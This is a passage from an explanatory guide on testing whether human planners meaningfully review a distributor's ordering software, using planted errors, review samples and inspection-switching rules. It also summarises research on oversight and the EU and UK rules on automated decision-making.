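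The distributor's follow-directly route comes much closer. Nobody examines those 8,950 orders individually, and most are routine, so planners could probably forget how to calculate a top-up of paper bags without much harm. But in the second-look queue, the company pays for the planner's judgement of the quantity, so it should keep testing that judgement however good the software becomes.

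## What to do with the results, and what regulators ask to see

Suppose one week's review sample from the second-look queue contains 12 uncaught errors in 100 orders, when the distributor's planners normally leave about five. If the planners were still catching 60% of errors, a week that bad would happen only about once in 500 weeks, so something has probably changed. The company can treat the bad sample as a trigger, just as it does an odd order, and give it its own response, responsible person and time limit.

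To limit the damage, the supply manager should first list the orders that planners accepted in the past week and suppliers haven't yet shipped, and hold the doubtful ones. The company then re-examines the class of orders that the errors came from. If seven of the 12 errors are in orders for chilled food from two suppliers, a reviewer should check every order from those suppliers since the last clean sample, including those on the follow-directly route. Reviewing 90 orders would take six hours. Rechecking everything that one planner approved would take longer, and would find fewer errors if the real fault is a corrupted price file.

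### Finding the cause

The reviewer has to count the errors that planners caught as well as the ones they missed, because 12 missed errors can have different causes. If only 12 of the 100 recommendations were wrong, the planners caught none of them. If 30 were wrong, the planners caught 18 and did as well as they ever have, but the software has become much worse.

| Possible cause | Evidence that points to it | Change to make |
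|---|---|---|
| Model | More recommendations are wrong on both routes, while planners catch their usual share of planted errors | Repair the software or go back to the old version; send the affected products for a second look until then |
| Threshold | Errors rise on the follow-directly route but not in the queue | Move the trigger or add a new one |
| Interface | Planners doubted the orders but approved them, or needed a record that was hard to reach | Change the screen |
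| Workload | All the planners miss more on busy days | Shorten the queue or add staff |
| Person | One planner misses planted errors that colleagues with similar queues catch | Talk to the planner |

The causes can combine, since a worse model sets off more triggers and leaves less time for each order. It makes sense to look at the person last, because results for one planner are noisy and a manager who starts there may retrain somebody when the fault is in a price file. Once the company has found the cause and changed the routes, it should sample the same class of orders again to see whether the change worked.

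### Switching between levels of inspection

A company also needs a rule for how much to sample after a bad result and when to relax the checks. Factories have used such rules for decades in acceptance sampling, where a buyer examines a sample from each delivery, or lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot. ISO 2859-1, an international standard based on an American military one, has normal, tightened and reduced levels of inspection. Tightened inspection usually keeps the sample the same size but allows fewer faults, and reduced inspection cuts the sample to about two-fifths.

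| Switch | Rule for lots | Distributor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two lots out of five or fewer in a row fail | Two weekly samples out of five fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass | Five weekly samples in a row pass |
| Tightened to a stop | Five lots in total fail during tightened inspection | Five weekly samples in total fail |
| Normal to reduced | A run of at least ten lots passes, production is steady and the person in charge agrees | Ten weekly samples in a row pass, and the software, team and product range haven't changed |
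| Reduced to normal | One lot fails, or production becomes irregular | One weekly sample fails, or any of those things changes |

Suppose the distributor treats each week's second-look queue as a lot and samples 100 orders from it. The week fails if nine or more of them contain uncaught errors. If the reviewer recognises every error, a team that catches 60% of errors fails about 4% of weeks, and one that has slipped to 20% fails 57%. The two-in-five rule separates the two teams much more clearly. The first team would move to tightened inspection by chance about once in four years, while the second has an 89% chance of doing so within five weeks.

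Under tightened inspection, a week might fail at seven errors instead of nine. A team still at 20% would then reach the stop in about six weeks. The rule is rather strict for a team that has recovered. Such a team would need nine weeks on average to return to normal and would still have a 9% chance of reaching the stop.

A buyer can stop accepting deliveries until the supplier fixes its process, but the distributor must keep supplying shops with food even when it stops accepting the software's quantities. It therefore has to decide in advance how it will set quantities for the affected products in the meantime. Planners could set them without the software, or the distributor could repeat the last accepted quantities.

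Reduced inspection suits people less well than machines, because a long run of success leads people to check less. Ten good lots suggest that a machine is running steadily, and ten good weeks suggest that planners are attentive now, since a team at 20% would almost never manage them. The company could cut the sample from 100 orders to 40, which would save four hours a week, but it should keep planting errors at the usual rate.

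### When one planner keeps missing errors

If a planner fails two rounds of planted errors in a row, the cause is probably not bad luck. The manager should go through the missed orders with the planner and ask what they looked at, how much time they had and whether the tests were fair. Depending on the answers, the planner might need a shorter queue, a source checklist, some weeks of working beside a colleague, or a different job. Discipline is appropriate for false records, such as claiming to have read a price list that the planner never opened, but disciplining planners for honest misses would teach them to hide their doubts.

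Many organisations retrain people who score poorly, as EU airports must do with screeners. Some of the best evidence on whether retraining works comes from phishing tests, in which employers send staff fake versions of the emails criminals use to trick people into clicking harmful links. Anyone who clicks sees a training page, much as a planner might after missing a planted error.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month randomised experiment with over 19,500 staff at UC San Diego Health. The health system sent staff ten different fake phishing emails. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an ordinary error message.

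On average, about 14% of the control group and 12% of the training groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 14%), after adjusting for which emails people got and when. The effect is probably real, but it amounts to about one fewer click for every 60 emails. How recently people had completed their compulsory annual security course made no significant difference.

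The choice of email mattered far more. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on a message about an Outlook password and 31% on one about holiday policy. If an employer without a control group switched to more obvious fakes, it could easily credit its training for the drop in clicks. The distributor could make the same mistake with its planted errors, so it should keep their difficulty steady when it compares results before and after retraining.

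The 1.7 points measure the effect of a policy of training people who fail, not the effect of training on someone who absorbs it. The training groups included people who never clicked and so never saw the training. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and only 24% were completed. People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later than people in the same groups who hadn't, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Among people who got a page of plain text, each extra session they completed was associated with 18.5% *higher* odds of failing, but only people who keep failing can complete several sessions.

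Ho and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which people who were trained did no better than people who were only warned about the consequences of failing again. Much of the benefit of training may therefore come from the reminder.

This is good evidence against sending a planner to a web page after a missed test. It is weaker evidence against retraining in general, because email security is a distraction from a nurse's job, while checking orders is a large part of a planner's. Half an hour with a colleague and a few real price lists would probably get more attention, but it will help only if the planner didn't know something, such as where to find pack sizes. If the planner knew but had no time to look, the manager should shorten the queue. With five planners, the distributor can't realistically detect a gain of one or two points, so it shouldn't assume that a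 better result in the next round means retraining worked.

### Scores or shared lessons

Radiologists have tried two ways to learn from each other's mistakes. In scored peer review, a radiologist reading a new scan also grades a colleague's report on an earlier one. The American College of Radiology's programme, RADPEER, has grades for agreement, an understandable miss, and a miss that most radiologists would have avoided. A department can then work out how often colleagues disagreed with each radiologist.

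The weakness of grading colleagues' work is that a bad grade can cause trouble for someone who may be grading the reviewer next month. In *Peer Feedback, Learning, and Improvement* (2017), Larson, Donnelly and colleagues argue for peer learning instead. Radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, including good catches, and discuss them in a meeting without scores or blame. This should bring more mistakes into the open, but it can't produce an error rate, because people choose which cases to submit. It may also fail to identify someone whose work is dangerous. There is little direct evidence that either approach reduces diagnostic errors.

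The distributor can use the random review sample to measure error rates for the team and for each route, and a monthly meeting to discuss interesting cases, including orders that a planner nearly approved. In a team of five, everyone knows who orders the fish, so leaving out names won't hide much. Planners will judge whether it is safe to admit a mistake in the meeting by what happened to the last person who did. The company should therefore keep repeated failures to catch planted errors out of the meeting, and tell planners in advance how it will handle them.

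### How people meet a target for overrides

A very low override rate is a reason to look more closely, but planners can meet a required minimum without reviewing orders more carefully. Suppose a manager tells planners to change at least 10% of the orders in the second-look queue, where about 11% are wrong. A planner with 200 orders a week can meet that target in a couple of minutes by adding one case to 20 orders for paper bags, and the log will show an override rate close to the error rate. A maximum is even easier to meet, because the planner can approve everything or adjust the stock count until the software proposes the desired quantity.

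The right rate also depends on how accurate the software is. TechDispatch's *Human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, describes an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. They may have deferred to it too much, but officers with perfect judgement would also agree 95% of the time with a system that was right in 95% of cases.

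The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, wanted organisations to flag reviewers who both routinely agree with an AI system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The second condition matters because reviewers should routinely agree with a good system.

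The company should not tie anyone's bonus to the override rate. Detection rates on planted errors are harder to fake, as long as any target for them is paired with a target for false overrides.

### Removing the reviewer or the software

Sometimes the results show that even conscientious planners catch hardly any of the software's errors. The company is then paying for a check that mainly makes it feel safer. It can let the software decide alone or stop using it for those decisions. The choice depends on how well planners do unaided, which the company can find out by withholding the software's recommendations in some cases.

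Suppose an uncaught error on a large order of fresh fish costs €5,000, and planners catch only one in ten of the software's errors. If the software is wrong on 6% of these orders, errors cost an average of €270 an order even with the check. If planners working alone would get 4% wrong, their errors would cost an average of €200 an order, so the company should stop using the software for these orders. If the software were wrong on only 2%, its errors would cost an average of €100 an order without any checks, and the company should let it order alone.

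If ordering is fully automated, someone still needs to review a random sample of the orders. Withdrawing the AI requires planners who can still set orders by hand. Removing the human reviewer from decisions about people brings legal duties that don't apply to fish orders.

### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Many governments deal with the risks of algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies ask, such as noticing when a recommendation is wrong. The policies therefore give false reassurance, he argued, which helps agencies justify algorithms they shouldn't be using and shifts the blame for failures to the staff who use the algorithms.

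Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The plan would then need public review and approval.

People do catch errors under some conditions. In the German breast screening study, radiologists changed their verdict after 1,077 of the software's safety-net alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. But the software was checking radiologists who had already decided, so the study supports that arrangement more than oversight in general. A human reviewer can also do more than catch errors. Someone refused a benefit may want to explain their situation to a person who can be held responsible. That is a good reason to have a reviewer with real power, but a rushed official who approves everything doesn't give them that chance either.

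Johann Laux, whose proposals TechDispatch summarises, accepts that overseers will be fallible or biased and asks how institutions can allow for this. The proposals include rotating overseers, having several people decide together, making oversight open to challenge in court and publishing test results. Laux says these measures, which are close to what Green wants, would not guarantee risk-free AI.

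Green's argument is strongest against untested oversight, which is probably most oversight. It is much weaker against an organisation that can show, using planted errors and review samples, that its reviewers catch 60% of mistakes and rarely change a correct decision to a wrong one. But a detection rate cannot show whether an agency should be scoring people for that purpose at all.

### What the law requires

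Most of the law on this subject protects people from decisions made about them, so it doesn't cover an order for tinned tomatoes. It would apply if the distributor used similar software to reject job applicants.

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and have no meaningful human involvement. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

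Britain relaxed its own rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law moved from a general ban with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and get a human to review it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says organisations normally have a month to respond. Tighter restrictions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

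Under both laws, a great deal depends on whether the human involvement is meaningful. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says that the involvement must be active and come before the decision takes effect. The reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome. This should happen for every decision. Ad hoc spot-checking "isn't sufficient" because it leaves some decisions unchecked.

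Review sampling therefore can't turn an automated decision into a human one. Suppose the distributor's software rejected 900 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter later reviewed 50 of the rejections. On the ICO's reading, all 900 rejections would count as solely automated. The distributor could still do this lawfully in Britain with the right safeguards, but it couldn't describe the software as decision support.

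ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers using automated recruitment tools thought the tools only supported decisions. But the evidence suggested that hiring managers read the applications of high scorers and were unlikely to look properly at those of low scorers before rejecting them. In one case study, the manager had been trained to review every score. Any good candidates the software had marked down would be among the unread applications, so a review sample that covered only the shortlist would never find them.

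The EU's AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many hiring tools. Article 14 is about design. It requires these systems to let people understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 covers the organisations that use them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
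- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace.

Neither article sets a sample size or a minimum detection rate, or requires planted errors. Six months of logs may also be too short for some tests. The comparison of planners' unaided skill described earlier needed two 14-week periods, or 28 weeks.

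These duties don't apply yet. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product. The original date was 2 August 2026. The amending law cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A broader duty already requires organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. This would cover the planners if the distributor operates in the EU and its ordering software counts as AI.

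### What regulators suggest

The most practical document is the ICO's audit toolkit. The ICO's *Human review* lists ways to meet the regulator's expectations separately from options to consider. Neither list is legally binding, but an organisation that ignores the first may find it harder to show that it complies with the law.

| The ICO expects | The ICO offers as an option |
|---|---|
| A test plan that states the sampling method and size, target accuracy and acceptable error rate | Manual review if automated decisions fall below the acceptable level |
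| A log of overrides, with reasons | "Mystery shopping" with misleading information |
| A manageable caseload, and enough time for each review | Checklists and standard procedures for reviewers |
| A way to re-review or overturn decisions, for example after one "rogue" reviewer | A fallback to manual or partly manual work while developers fix the system |

The toolkit's description of mystery shopping is confusingly worded, but like a planted error, it seems meant to test whether the reviewer's input is meaningful. The toolkit doesn't specify a sample size, so an organisation has to justify its own, and "10% of decisions" would be a poor answer unless the organisation also states what error rate the sample can detect.

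An override log also has to contain more than a claim that people check the AI's outputs. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and 2% reported no oversight. The employers in the recruitment study would probably also have said they checked.

The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is less settled than the toolkit. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a draft under consultation that will inform a statutory code of practice. Regulations now require the ICO to prepare that code, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). In November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so the advice on spot checks could change. The draft also recommends monitoring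 how often reviewers change decisions that people challenge, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. This monitoring is useful but misses errors that nobody challenges.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's 2025 guide treats testing and monitoring as good practice for making human intervention meaningful. An organisation that ignored the guide's advice on override rates and training, described earlier, wouldn't automatically be breaking the law.

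TechDispatch says it offers no legal interpretation. It recommends regular external audits of how far staff depend on the system, whether they see its output before or after making their own judgement, and whether they have enough time. It points out that reviewers who check a sample of cases usually find an error only after the decision has taken effect, and that people whose cases aren't sampled may get no remedy. It therefore suggests samples that represent different groups of people, higher sampling rates for risky or low-confidence cases, and openness about the method.

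It also recommends "awareness checkpoints", such as simulated anomalies. It says that planted images at airports prevent complacency, but the airport study described earlier doesn't support a claim that strong.
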